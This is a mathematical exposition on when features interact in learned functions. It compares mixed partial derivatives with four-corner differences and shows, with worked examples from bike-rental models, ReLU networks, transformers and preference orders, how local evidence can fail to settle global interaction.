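# Local and Global Feature Interaction in Learned Functions

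## What it means for two features to interact

In machine learning and statistics, two features of a function interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. A feature is an input variable or, inside a neural network, an internal variable that later layers take as input. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the phrase "not good" as a simple example, because a model that scores the sentiment of a film review has to combine the two words to produce a negative score. They trace the study of interaction to nineteenth-century farming experiments at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert tested every combination of the treatments.

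People who try to explain a trained model often look at its behaviour around one or a few inputs, then try to generalise to the whole model. Interaction makes this risky because two features may show no sign of interacting near those inputs and still interact elsewhere.

A learned function is a rule, fitted to data by a training procedure, that turns a list of feature values into a prediction. One example is a model f that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, trained on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) data set. The data set holds hourly rental counts from the Capital Bikeshare system in Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012, along with weather and calendar information. One feature is the hour of the day, from 0 to 23. Another is "working day", which equals 1 if the day is neither a weekend nor a holiday and 0 otherwise. The domain of f is the set of inputs it accepts.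 If hour and working day were the only features, the domain would have 48 points. With numeric features, the domain is usually a box, meaning that each feature ranges over its own interval regardless of the other features' values.

Hour and working day clearly interact. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) examines a model in which bike rentals peak at about 7:30 and 17:00 on weekdays, when people commute, but have one broad peak between about 13:00 and 16:00 at weekends. A model that adds an hour effect to a working-day effect cannot reproduce this, because it uses the same hourly curve for every day and can only shift it up or down. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, shows that additive models tend to forecast commuter peaks at weekends and underestimate them on working days. Adding terms that combine hour with working day cut the mean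 error from 9.7% to 7.8% of maximum demand.

### Additive decomposition

The definition in common use goes back to Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Two features x₁ and x₂ interact in f if the change in f that results from changing x₁ depends on the value of x₂. If they do not interact, f has an additive decomposition:

f(x) = g(x without x₁) + h(x without x₂)

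Two features x₁ and x₂ interact in f when f cannot be written as a sum g + h in which neither term depends on both x₁ and x₂. The functions g and h are otherwise unrestricted. They may be arbitrarily nonlinear, and both may depend on all the remaining features.

For larger sets, Tsang, Enouen and Liu say that a function has an interaction among the features in a set if and only if it cannot be written as a sum of subfunctions, one for each feature in the set, where each subfunction leaves out its corresponding feature. For example, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has no three-way interaction because each term leaves out one feature, although every pair of features interacts. The product x₁x₂x₃ does have a three-way interaction.

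If three features interact, then every pair of them interacts too. Suppose x₁ and x₂ did not interact. Then f would be a sum of one term without x₁ and one without x₂, and adding a zero term as the one without x₃ would give the form that rules out a three-way interaction. If a feature interacts with no other feature, f is a function of that feature alone plus a function of all the others (*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, 2023).

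Interaction is a property of the function, unlike correlation, which is a property of the data, such as warm days tending to be sunny. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that neither implies the other.

One also cannot determine whether features interact in a model by examining its parts separately. Friedman and Popescu, whose models are sums of simple rules, warn that rules involving the same two variables can combine to weaken or even eliminate the interaction between those variables. For example, x₁ and x₂ interact in both max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂), but not in the sum of these functions, which is x₁ + x₂.

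Whether two features interact also depends on the output scale. For positive inputs, the product x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. A claim that two features interact therefore applies only to a particular output. Two features may interact in a classifier's probability but not in the logarithm of that probability, or vice versa.

How much of a function to credit to the interaction is a separate and murkier matter. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* considers x₁x₂ when both features are positive. The formula seems to be pure interaction, yet raising x₁ always raises the output, so it would be odd to deny x₁ an effect of its own. Write m₁ and m₂ for the average values of the two features. Then

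x₁x₂ = (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂) + m₂x₁ + m₁x₂ − m₁m₂

and the right-hand side has a separate term for each feature, plus a smaller product. Unless one imposes further constraints, as the chapter notes, effects can move freely between the individual terms and the joint one. But no such reshuffling gets rid of the joint term altogether. Whether an additive decomposition exists has a definite answer, even where the size of each part depends on a convention.

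### The mixed partial derivative and the four-corner difference

One standard way to measure the failure of additivity is the mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which is the rate at which the slope of f in x₁ changes as x₂ changes. If f is additive in the two features, its slope in x₁ does not depend on x₂, so the mixed partial derivative is zero. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of f at a point. Its diagonal entries measure how f curves in each feature alone, and its off-diagonal entries are the mixed partial derivatives for each pair of features.

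The four-corner difference needs no derivatives. Choose two values of each feature, a₁ and b₁ for x₁ and a₂ and b₂ for x₂, hold everything else fixed, and compute

Δ = f(a₁, a₂) − f(b₁, a₂) − f(a₁, b₂) + f(b₁, b₂)

This is a difference of differences. It is the effect of moving x₁ from b₁ to a₁ when x₂ equals a₂, minus the effect of the same move when x₂ equals b₂. Because it uses only four values of the function, it also works for features such as working day, for which the function has no slope.

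In an invented example, a model predicts 480 rentals at 8:00 and 200 at noon on a working day, and 110 at 8:00 and 350 at noon on a day off. Changing the time from noon to 8:00 raises the prediction by 280 on the working day and lowers it by 240 on the day off. The four-corner difference is 480 − 200 − 110 + 350 = 520.

Every additive function has a four-corner difference of zero, so when an additive model approximates this function, its errors at the corners must have a four-corner difference of 520. That difference adds two of the errors and subtracts the other two, so any additive model, however flexible its hourly curve, must be off by at least 130 rentals at one or more of the corners.

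Try both devices on the two simplest functions. For x₁ + x₂ the slope in x₁ is 1 everywhere, so the mixed partial derivative is 0. The four-corner difference is (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + a₂) − (a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₂), in which everything cancels. For x₁x₂ the slope in x₁ is x₂, so the mixed partial derivative is 1. The four-corner difference is

a₁a₂ − b₁a₂ − a₁b₂ + b₁b₂ = (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

which is the area of the rectangle when a₁ > b₁ and a₂ > b₂. With corners at 1 and 3 for x₁ and at 1 and 2 for x₂, it is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the rectangle does have area 2.

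This is no accident. Whenever f is twice continuously differentiable, the four-corner difference equals the integral of the mixed partial derivative over the rectangle. To see why, fix x₂ at some value t and integrate the mixed partial derivative over x₁ from b₁ to a₁. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is the slope in x₂ at one side of the rectangle minus the slope at the other:

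∂f/∂x₂(a₁, t) − ∂f/∂x₂(b₁, t)

Integrating over t from b₂ to a₂ turns the left-hand term into f(a₁, a₂) − f(a₁, b₂) and the right-hand term into f(b₁, a₂) − f(b₁, b₂). Subtracting the second from the first gives Δ.

Dividing Δ by the area of the rectangle therefore gives the average mixed partial derivative inside it. On a very small rectangle, this average is close to the derivative at a point, which is why *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) treats the four-corner difference as a discrete version of the derivative. On a large rectangle, the difference measures how far the function's value at the fourth corner lies from the plane through its values at the other three.

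One rectangle is not enough to establish additivity, since positive and negative values inside it can cancel. For x₁²x₂ the mixed partial derivative is 2x₁. On the rectangle with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1 the four-corner difference is 0, although on the right-hand half of that rectangle it is 1. All rectangles together are enough. If Δ is zero for every rectangle in a box, fix b₁ and b₂, let the other corner be any point (x₁, x₂), and rearrange:

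f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, b₂) + f(b₁, x₂) − f(b₁, b₂)

That is an additive decomposition. The same argument works with more features, provided Δ is zero at every setting of the others. For smooth functions, if the mixed partial derivative is zero throughout the box, the integral identity makes every Δ zero, so f is additive. *META-ANOVA* (2024), which proposes a way to screen for interactions, also uses the fundamental theorem of calculus in its proof to split a function into two parts.

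The mixed partial derivative and the four-corner difference can disagree on functions with creases. ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the basic building block of many neural networks, equals x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its mixed partial derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease x₁ + x₂ = 0, where it does not exist. Yet its four-corner difference, with corners at −1 and 1, is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. For this reason, Tsang, Enouen and Liu note that the derivative test does not apply to networks built from such functions.

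### The local and the global question

Two features interact locally at a point if the mixed partial derivative of f is non-zero there. They interact locally on a region, usually a smaller box inside the domain, if f has no additive decomposition on that region. They interact globally if f has no additive decomposition over its whole domain.

In the yes-or-no sense, an interaction cannot be "only local", because two features that interact on any sub-box of the domain, however small, also interact on the whole domain. If f = g + h holds on the whole domain, the same g and h work on every part of it, so if no additive decomposition exists on some part, none exists on the whole. For a twice continuously differentiable f, a non-zero mixed partial derivative at a single point is also enough. By continuity, the derivative keeps its sign on a small rectangle around the point, so the four-corner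 difference of that rectangle cannot be zero. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu accordingly count a pair as interacting if a local interaction occurs at any setting of the other features.

The reverse inference fails. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + max(0, x₁)³ · max(0, x₂)³

which is twice continuously differentiable. Wherever either feature is negative, the last term vanishes and f is exactly x₁ + x₂. Someone who examines the model around (−2, 1) will find a mixed partial derivative of zero and four-corner differences of zero, and will be right about that neighbourhood. At (2, 1) the mixed partial derivative is 36. Trained models often behave in this way because of flat regions, where the output barely changes with the features.

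Two features of a smooth function f on a box interact globally if the mixed partial derivative of f with respect to them is non-zero somewhere in the box. One such point is enough to prove the interaction. If the derivative is zero at every point tested, the features may still interact elsewhere, unless f belongs to a class of functions, such as polynomials, whose behaviour on a small patch determines their behaviour everywhere.

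### Strength and averages

People often need to know how strong an interaction is, not just whether it exists. The function x₁ + x₂ + 0.0001x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but on the square where both features run from 0 to 1, an additive function can match it to within 0.000025, so for most purposes it can be treated as additive. An interaction's local strength can be higher or lower than its global strength, because it may be strong in one place and negligible in another, or may vanish when averaged over the domain.

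Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, gives a clear example of cancellation. The artificial function there depends on eight features, and the only term that contains x₄ and x₅ is

15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2)

The mixed partial derivative in x₄ and x₅ is 15(x₆ + 0.2). It equals 33 when x₆ is 2, −27 when x₆ is −2, and 3 when x₆ is 0. Since x₆ follows a normal distribution with mean zero, the average is also 3. Friedman fitted a model to data from this function and plotted the joint effect of x₄ and x₅. The average plot was nearly flat, while the plots at x₆ = 2 and x₆ = −2 showed strong interactions of opposite sign. Someone who saw only the average plot would wrongly conclude that the two features act independently.

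Squaring the mixed partial derivative before averaging it prevents this kind of cancellation. Under Friedman and Popescu's criterion, two numeric features interact if the average of the squared derivative is greater than zero. But this average is taken over a distribution of inputs, so it can be zero even when the features interact in a part of the domain to which that distribution gives no weight.

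### Confined and pervasive interaction

Functions with a global interaction can differ greatly in where in the domain the interaction occurs. In the example with cubes, it is confined to the quadrant where both features are positive, and the domain can be cut so that the function is exactly additive on the rest. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the interaction is confined to the crease. The function is additive on any region that lies wholly on one side of the crease, but not on any open region that crosses it. An interaction is pervasive when the function has no additive decomposition on any open region. The product x₁x₂ is the simplest example, since its mixed partial derivative is 1 everywhere.

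An interaction can be pervasive even if the mixed partial derivative is zero at some points. Tsang, Enouen and Liu illustrate their definition with sin(x₁ + x₂), whose mixed partial derivative, −sin(x₁ + x₂), is zero along every line where x₁ + x₂ is a multiple of π. Testing only a point on one of those lines would miss the interaction. But the lines have no width, so every open region contains points where the derivative is non-zero, and the function is not additive on any such region.

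An interaction may be confined to part of the domain or pervasive, meaning that every open region contains some of it. If it is confined, even an exact examination of one region may find no interaction, and dividing the domain into regions may leave most of them without any. Dividing the domain can at best make a pervasive interaction weak within each region. The interaction may already be too weak over most of the domain for any practical measurement to distinguish it from zero.

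## Theorems on when a local finding settles the whole function

Whether a finding about one region settles the question for the whole domain depends on the kind of function and the shape of the domain. There is an exact theorem for the simplest domain, a box.

### The theorem on a box

Let f be twice continuously differentiable on a box. Then f has an additive decomposition in x₁ and x₂ exactly when the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero at every point of the box.

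If a function is additive, its slope in x₁ does not depend on x₂, so its mixed partial derivative is zero. The converse follows from the integral identity for the four-corner difference, but a proof that tracks the slope shows more clearly where the shape of the domain matters.

Write w for all the remaining features, suppose the mixed partial derivative is zero everywhere, and pick reference values b₁ and b₂. Keep x₁ and w fixed and move the second feature in a straight line from x₂ to b₂. The slope in x₁ stays the same all the way, because its rate of change is zero. So the slope in x₁ at (x₁, x₂, w) equals the slope in x₁ at (x₁, b₂, w). Integrating both slopes from b₁ to x₁ gives

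f(x₁, x₂, w) − f(b₁, x₂, w) = f(x₁, b₂, w) − f(b₁, b₂, w)

Moving f(b₁, x₂, w) to the right-hand side gives an additive decomposition.

The proof uses line segments parallel to the axes, which never leave the domain if it is a box. On other domains the segments may leave, and the theorem can then fail.

The last equation also shows that rectangles sharing the corner (b₁, b₂) are enough to establish additivity, which saves computation. Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, describe eight ways to compute the mixed partial derivative of a fitted network, four of which use four-corner differences. Two of those four compare every pair of data points, so the computation grows with the square of the number of points. The other two fix one corner at the median of the data, so it grows only linearly.

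The theorem extends from two features to blocks of features. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders, which are functions that turn a short list of hidden variables into an image. Each object in the image has its own block of variables, such as the coordinates of a ball. A decoder is additive if the image is a sum of images, each computed from a different block. Proposition 7 states that a twice continuously differentiable decoder, defined for all values of its variables, is additive exactly when the Hessian of every output is block diagonal, meaning that the mixed partial derivative is zero for every pair of variables from different blocks.

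Their proof follows the same path as the one above. The slopes within a block do not change when the variables outside it move to zero. Integrating along a path from the origin to z then gives

f(z) = f(0) + Σ [f(z with every block except B set to zero) − f(0)]

where the sum runs over the blocks B. Checking pairs is therefore enough to split a function into any number of parts, and no third or higher derivatives are needed. The proposition also explains an earlier training method that penalised the off-diagonal entries of a decoder's Hessian. Its inventors had found that the penalty helped to separate the factors behind an image, and Lachapelle and colleagues point out that driving those entries to zero is the same as making the decoder additive.

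### How much of the box needs checking

Nobody can compute a derivative at every point. Continuity reduces the work slightly, because a continuous derivative that is zero on a dense set (one with points arbitrarily close to every point of the box) is zero everywhere. Reducing the work further requires knowing more about f.

If f is quadratic, the mixed partial derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ at one point gives its value everywhere, because this derivative is constant and equal to the coefficient of x₁x₂.

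If the mixed partial derivative of a polynomial of degree d ≥ 2 in two features is zero at every point of a (d − 1) × (d − 1) grid, it is zero everywhere, so the features do not interact. The derivative is a polynomial of degree at most d − 2. Along each row of the grid it has d − 1 zeros, more than a non-zero polynomial of that degree in one variable can have, so it is zero along the whole row. Every vertical line crosses all d − 1 rows, so by the same argument the derivative is zero along that line too. A cubic therefore needs a grid of four points. One point is not enough, because the mixed partial derivative of x₁²x₂ is 2x₁, which is zero when x₁ = 0 but not elsewhere.

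Polynomials belong to the larger class of real-analytic functions. A function is real-analytic if, near every point of its domain, it equals the sum of its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. Examples include sines, exponentials, and their sums, products and compositions. If a real-analytic function is additive on any open part of a box, however small, it is additive on the whole box.

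This follows from the identity theorem. The mixed partial derivative of a real-analytic function is itself real-analytic. Consider the set of points where this derivative and all its own derivatives are zero. At any point in the set, every term of the Taylor series is zero, so nearby points are also in the set. By continuity, so is any limit of points in the set. In a box, a non-empty set with both properties is the whole box. So if the mixed partial derivative is zero on an open region, it is zero throughout the box, and the theorem on a box applies.

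It follows that a real-analytic function on a box cannot have a confined interaction, only a pervasive one or none. Either the mixed partial derivative is zero throughout the box, or the points where it is zero, such as the lines in the earlier example sin(x₁ + x₂), take up no volume. In exact arithmetic, evaluating the derivative at a single point drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore show with probability one whether the features interact.

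Smoothness alone offers no such guarantee. Let φ(t) = e^(−1/t) for positive t and 0 otherwise. This function has derivatives of every order, and all of them are zero at t = 0, so its Taylor series there is zero although the function is not. The product

φ(x₁ − p) · φ(q − x₁) · φ(x₂ − r) · φ(s − x₂)

is smooth, and it is positive only when x₁ lies between p and q and x₂ lies between r and s. Adding it to an additive function creates an interaction inside that rectangle and changes nothing outside. Someone who has checked the entire box except for one tiny rectangle still cannot rule out an interaction.

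For piecewise linear functions, even knowing the mixed partial derivative at a dense set of points may not show whether the features interact globally. As with ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the derivative is zero everywhere off the creases, and the points off the creases are dense. When both features range from 0 to 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9) is zero on 99.5% of the square but still has a global interaction.

The creases of a continuous piecewise linear function determine whether it is additive. Suppose two pieces meet along the crease n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ = c. The pieces agree on the crease, so they differ by a multiple k of n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ − c, and crossing the crease changes the slope in x₁ by kn₁. If n₁ and n₂ are both non-zero, a move in x₂ alone can cross the crease and change the slope in x₁, which is an interaction. If every crease is parallel to an axis, a move in x₂ never changes the slope in x₁, so the function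 is additive. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| is additive because its creases lie along the axes. The functions max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) both have a crease along x₁ = x₂, with opposite values of k, so their interactions cancel when the functions are added.

### Analytic and non-analytic networks

Many modern networks are real-analytic as defined mathematically. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) goes through the transformer, the standard design for language models, one component at a time. Matrix products and additions are real-analytic. So is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights by taking their exponentials and dividing each exponential by their total. The attention mechanism combines these operations, and a composition of real-analytic functions is real-analytic. Whether the whole network is real-analytic then depends on its activation function,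 the nonlinear function applied to each unit's output.

Two common activation functions, GELU and SiLU, meet this condition. GELU multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and SiLU is t/(1 + e^(−t)). Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, list both as real-analytic, along with softmax and the usual forms of normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by the square root of their variance plus a small constant. The constant has to be positive, because without it the formula divides by zero when all the numbers are equal. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) applies its arguments most directly to models with GELU or SiLU, layer normalisation and softmax, and calls the analytic treatment an idealisation.

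ReLU is not real-analytic. It is zero to the left of its crease and equals t to the right, whereas the identity theorem implies that a real-analytic function that is zero on an open interval is zero everywhere. Taking the maximum of several units also creates creases. Decision trees have jumps because they predict a constant within each of many boxes. Tong and colleagues also restrict their statement to models with a fixed computational graph, which perform the same sequence of operations for every input. A model that sends different inputs through different sub-networks can switch abruptly from one formula to another.

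For a transformer with GELU units and a fixed graph, exact additivity in a small open region would prove additivity everywhere, by the identity theorem. This has limited practical use because no numerical measurement can establish that a quantity is exactly zero. For example, the mixed partial derivative of GELU(x₁ + x₂) is about 0.8 when the features sum to 0 and about −7.5 × 10⁻²¹ when they sum to −10. The second value is not zero, but rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic would swamp it, so no practical test could distinguish GELU(x₁ + x₂) from ReLU(x₁ + x₂) near such inputs.

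An exact test would also fail in the opposite direction. Khoo and colleagues built 3,744 functions, some additive and some not, and trained a small network on samples from each. A network trained on an additive function approximates it with small errors, and there is no reason for those errors to be exactly additive. If they are not, the network has a pervasive interaction, because its softplus activation, log(1 + e^t), is real-analytic. An exact test would then group it with the networks trained on non-additive functions. Khoo and colleagues therefore check whether the mixed partial derivative is below a small threshold.

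The identity theorem no longer helps when an interaction is only known to be below a threshold, not exactly zero, because an analytic function can be tiny in one region and large in another. For example, the function e^(50(x₁ + x₂ − 2))/2500 is real-analytic, and on the unit square its mixed partial derivative is about 2 × 10⁻²² at the centre and 1 at the corner (1, 1).

If the mixed partial derivative of a function f of two features is at most M in absolute value throughout a box with sides s₁ and s₂, then some additive function still stays within Ms₁s₂/4 of f on the box. The additive decomposition from the proof above is one such function when the reference point (b₁, b₂) is at the centre of the box. Its error at any point is a four-corner difference, which equals the integral of the mixed partial derivative over a rectangle of area at most s₁s₂/4. For x₁ + x₂ + 0.0001x₁x₂ on the unit square,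 the bound is 0.000025, the same figure as before.

To bound M from a finite number of tests, we must also assume a limit L on how fast the mixed partial derivative changes. If all tested values are at most ε in absolute value and every point of the box lies within distance r of a tested point, then M is at most ε + Lr. For a trained network, L may be unknown or very large. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of features, since the other features must vary too. A grid with ten values for each of ten features has ten billion points.

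### The shape of the domain

The results above assume that the domain is a box, and they can fail on other domains. For example, suppose the domain is the plane without the half-line where x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≥ 0. Let f equal x₁³ where both features are positive, and 0 everywhere else.

This function is twice continuously differentiable. At the border where x₁ = 0 and x₂ is positive, x₁³ and its first two derivatives are all 0, so the two formulas join smoothly. At the other border, where x₂ = 0, they do not match, but that border is the cut. The mixed partial derivative is zero at every point of the domain, because neither formula contains x₂. Yet the four-corner difference for the points (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) is

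1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

so f has no additive decomposition. The proof breaks down where it moves x₂ in a straight line. On the line x₁ = 1 the slope in x₁ is 3 above the cut and 0 below it. A zero rate of change keeps the slope constant only along an unbroken path, and the cut breaks this one.

Such cases cannot arise if the domain and all its slices are connected. A slice is the set of points in the domain at which one feature has a given value, and a set is connected, roughly, if it is in one piece. Suppose f is a twice continuously differentiable function of two features on an open domain that meets this condition, and its mixed partial derivative is zero. The slope in x₁ is constant along every slice with x₁ fixed, so it depends on x₁ alone. By the same argument, the slope in x₂ depends on x₂ alone. Subtracting the integrals of both slopes from f leaves a function with zero slope in both directions,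 which must be constant because the domain is connected. Therefore f is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Every convex domain, such as a disc, meets the condition because its slices are also convex.

A hole or a cut is not the only source of trouble. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, gives an example with a U-shaped domain made of three overlapping rectangles:

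- the left arm, with x₁ from 0 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 2
- the base, with x₁ from 2 to 5 and x₂ from −3 to 0
- the right arm, with x₁ from 4 to 7 and x₂ from −1 to 2

The function is x₁ + 2x₂ in the part of the right arm where x₂ is at least 0, and x₁ + x₂ everywhere else. It is additive on the left arm and base together, and on the base and right arm together. It is not additive on all three, because the term for positive x₂ would have to be x₂ on the left arm and 2x₂ on the right. With corners at 1 and 6 for x₁ and at 0 and 2 for x₂, the four-corner difference is 10 − 3 − 6 + 1 = 2. The slice at x₂ = 1 has two separate pieces, one in each arm.

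On a connected region with a gap, a function can depend on a variable even though its slope in that variable is zero everywhere. Lachapelle and colleagues construct a function with zero slope in the first variable whose value is 0.625 at (−½, −½) and about 0.607 at (½, −½). The gap lies between these two points, so a path joining them inside the region has to go around it.

### Preference orders

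Economists ran into this problem when they studied preference orders, which rank alternatives from worse to better. A function V represents an order if it gives the better of any two alternatives a higher number and equally good alternatives the same number. The order has an additive representation if some such V is a sum with one term for each feature. Many orders have an additive representation locally, meaning that every alternative has a neighbourhood on which some additive function represents the order.

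These local functions do not always combine into a global one. Wakker showed that one argument for combining them is invalid on general domains, and found it or close variants of it in several published papers, the earliest from 1959. In this argument, one covers the domain with overlapping rectangles, starts with the additive function on one rectangle, and rescales the function on each new rectangle to match the old ones on the overlap. The U-shaped domain shows one of the mistakes, which is that the combined function may be additive on the area already covered and on the new rectangle but not on the two together.

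Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, supply conditions under which the conclusion does hold. Their theorem concerns continuous orders on an open domain in which raising any feature makes an alternative better. Local additive representations then imply a global one if three kinds of set are connected:

- the domain
- every slice of the domain
- every indifference class, which is a set of all the alternatives that are equally good as some given one

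Two counterexamples show that neither the condition on slices nor the condition on indifference classes can be dropped. In the first, the slice at x₂ = ¼ is in two pieces, and the local additive functions impose contradictory requirements on the terms of a global one. In the second, the function x₁ + x₂ represents the order around every point but gives the same number to (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4), which are not equally good. The indifference classes of these two alternatives are not connected.

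Wakker gives a numerical example of this with three features. It starts with W = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 9 on a domain with two arms. A second function, V, equals W except in one arm, where it is half of W wherever W is positive. V defines the order. Halving does not change the ranking inside that arm, so W still represents the order around every point. But W is 6 at (−1, 8, 8), in the arm with the halving, and 3 at (16, −2, −2), in the other arm. V is 3 at both points, so they are equally good in the order, while W ranks the first higher.

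For functions, the conditions on the domain and its slices still apply, but the condition on indifference classes is unnecessary. The condition on slices ensures that the pieces fit together into one additive function, as Chateauneuf and Wakker explain, and the condition on indifference classes matters only for whether that function ranks the alternatives correctly. When we ask whether a given f is additive, we already know its values and do not need to recover them from a ranking. A box satisfies all three conditions. A convex domain always satisfies the two that apply to functions, but its indifference classes may be disconnected, so the result for orders can fail.

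### Functions that interact on every open region

The shape of the domain matters much less when the question is whether an interaction is pervasive. The clearest treatment is in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (Schell and Oberhauser, 2021), although its subject is different. It studies when one can recover independent signals, such as the voices of two speakers, from recordings that mix them. The method uses how each signal's value at one time depends on its value at another, described by a probability density ζ(x, y) of the values x and y at the two times.

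A function ζ is separable if it is a product ζ₁(x) · ζ₂(y), and strictly non-separable if it is not such a product on any open part of its domain. If ζ is positive, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ζ is separable exactly when log ζ is additive, and strictly non-separable exactly when log ζ has a pervasive interaction.

Their Lemma A.1 gives a test for separability when ζ is positive and twice continuously differentiable. On a convex domain, ζ is separable exactly when the mixed partial derivative of log ζ is zero everywhere. On any open domain, ζ is strictly non-separable exactly when the points where this derivative is non-zero are dense. The second statement needs no condition on the domain's shape because its proof uses only small discs. If the non-zero points are not dense, some disc contains none of them, and ζ is separable on that disc. Conversely, if ζ is separable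 on some open part of the domain, the derivative is zero there, so the non-zero points are not dense.

Schell and Oberhauser give an example showing that testing a model only at specially chosen points can miss a pervasive interaction. On the square where x and y run from 0 to 1, let log ζ equal e^(−1/(x − y)²), with the value 0 where x = y. Derivatives of every order are zero along the diagonal x = y, so no number of derivatives calculated there can detect the interaction. Away from the diagonal, the mixed partial derivative is non-zero except where x and y differ by √(2/3), or about 0.82. Schell and Oberhauser overlook these two extra lines, but their conclusion that the interaction is pervasive still holds because the remaining points are dense in the square.

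### The domain of a trained model

A fitted model's formula usually accepts every combination of feature values, so its domain is a box, but the data rarely fill that box. For example, the bicycle model will make a prediction for a January hour at 35 °C, though its training data contain nothing like it. Whether two features interact in the model can therefore depend on whether we consider the whole box or only the region where data occur. If the model is not real-analytic, even an exact absence of interaction in the data region does not rule out interaction elsewhere in the box.

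Lachapelle and colleagues tested how decoders behave in a region without training data. They trained the decoders on images of two balls at heights from 0 to 1 and left out every image in which both balls were in the upper half, so the training region is L-shaped. The L and its slices are connected, so a smooth function whose mixed partial derivative is zero on the L is additive there. Its values on the L also determine its only additive extension to the missing region, because every point there is one corner of a rectangle whose other three corners lie in the L, and the four-corner difference of an additive function is zero.

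A decoder that was additive by construction produced correct images with both balls high. A decoder without that restriction did not, even though it reproduced the training images with very little error. On images from the missing corner, a score for how well the learned variables matched the true heights averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the other. The additive rule extended correctly to that corner because the two balls contribute separately to these images. Nothing guarantees this in general. Additive decoders cannot represent images in which one object hides another, because what the hidden object adds to the image depends on where the other one is.

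If the data fall into separate clusters, derivatives may miss an interaction that the data contain. For example, suppose four clusters lie at the corners of a square, and a model predicts 1 throughout one cluster and 0 throughout the other three. The mixed partial derivative is zero at every data point, but a four-corner difference with one point in each cluster is 1. Features with only a few possible values, such as working day, are the extreme case of such clustering.

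Text is like this too. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its formula accepts any list of numbers of the right length. But the vocabulary is finite, so real prompts of limited length occupy only finitely many isolated points in that continuous space. Tong and colleagues extend a model's behaviour from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones along a straight line between their embeddings. They note that the values along the line are an extra assumption, which the training distribution does not determine.

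The identity theorem does not apply to the embeddings of real tokens, because they form a finite set, which contains no open region. An analytic function can be zero at every point of a finite set and non-zero almost everywhere else, so an analytic transformer may have a pervasive interaction between two embeddings and still show a four-corner difference of zero for every substitution of real tokens. A derivative at an embedding describes the model's response to nearby inputs that no text can produce, so the relevant test for a claim about words is to swap the words and compute the four-corner difference.

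## Worked functions in which the local and the global answer differ

A mixed partial derivative at one point and a four-corner difference on a large rectangle can give different answers about whether features interact in the same function, so relying on either alone can be misleading. The functions below are simple enough to check by hand.

### An interaction on a crease

On the unit square, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has its crease along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. As with ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the mixed partial derivative is zero everywhere off the crease, but the four-corner difference over the whole square is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

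Small rectangles usually miss this interaction too. A square of side 0.01 at a random position in the unit square crosses the crease only about 2% of the time. If the crease runs from corner to corner of the small square, the four-corner difference is 0.01, and dividing by the area gives 100. With a side of 0.001, the result is 1,000. For a smooth function, this ratio would approach the mixed partial derivative as the square shrank. Here it grows without limit because the whole interaction lies on a line, which has no area.

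The four-corner difference can miss the interaction even on a large rectangle. The square where both features run from 0.5 to 1 covers a quarter of the domain, but the crease touches it only at one corner, so the difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

### Saturation

A model is saturated at an input when its output barely responds to small changes in a feature that matters over a wider range. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) rises with either feature until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network that computes this function.

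At (1, 1) both slopes and the mixed partial derivative are zero. Lowering either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but lowering both brings it to 0, so the four-corner difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The difference is negative because the features are substitutes, meaning that once one of them is 1, the other adds nothing. A sentiment model would behave this way if "dreadful" and "unwatchable" were each enough for the worst possible score. Deleting either word alone would then leave the score unchanged, which would suggest that neither word mattered.

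This is the previous function's interaction with the sign reversed, because min(1, x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's remedy, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's value with its value at a reference input instead of using slopes. With (0, 0) as the reference, it credits each feature with 0.5 of the output at (1, 1), so it recovers the importance that the slopes miss. But it also gives 0.5 to each feature of (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is additive, so credit for single features does not show whether they interact.

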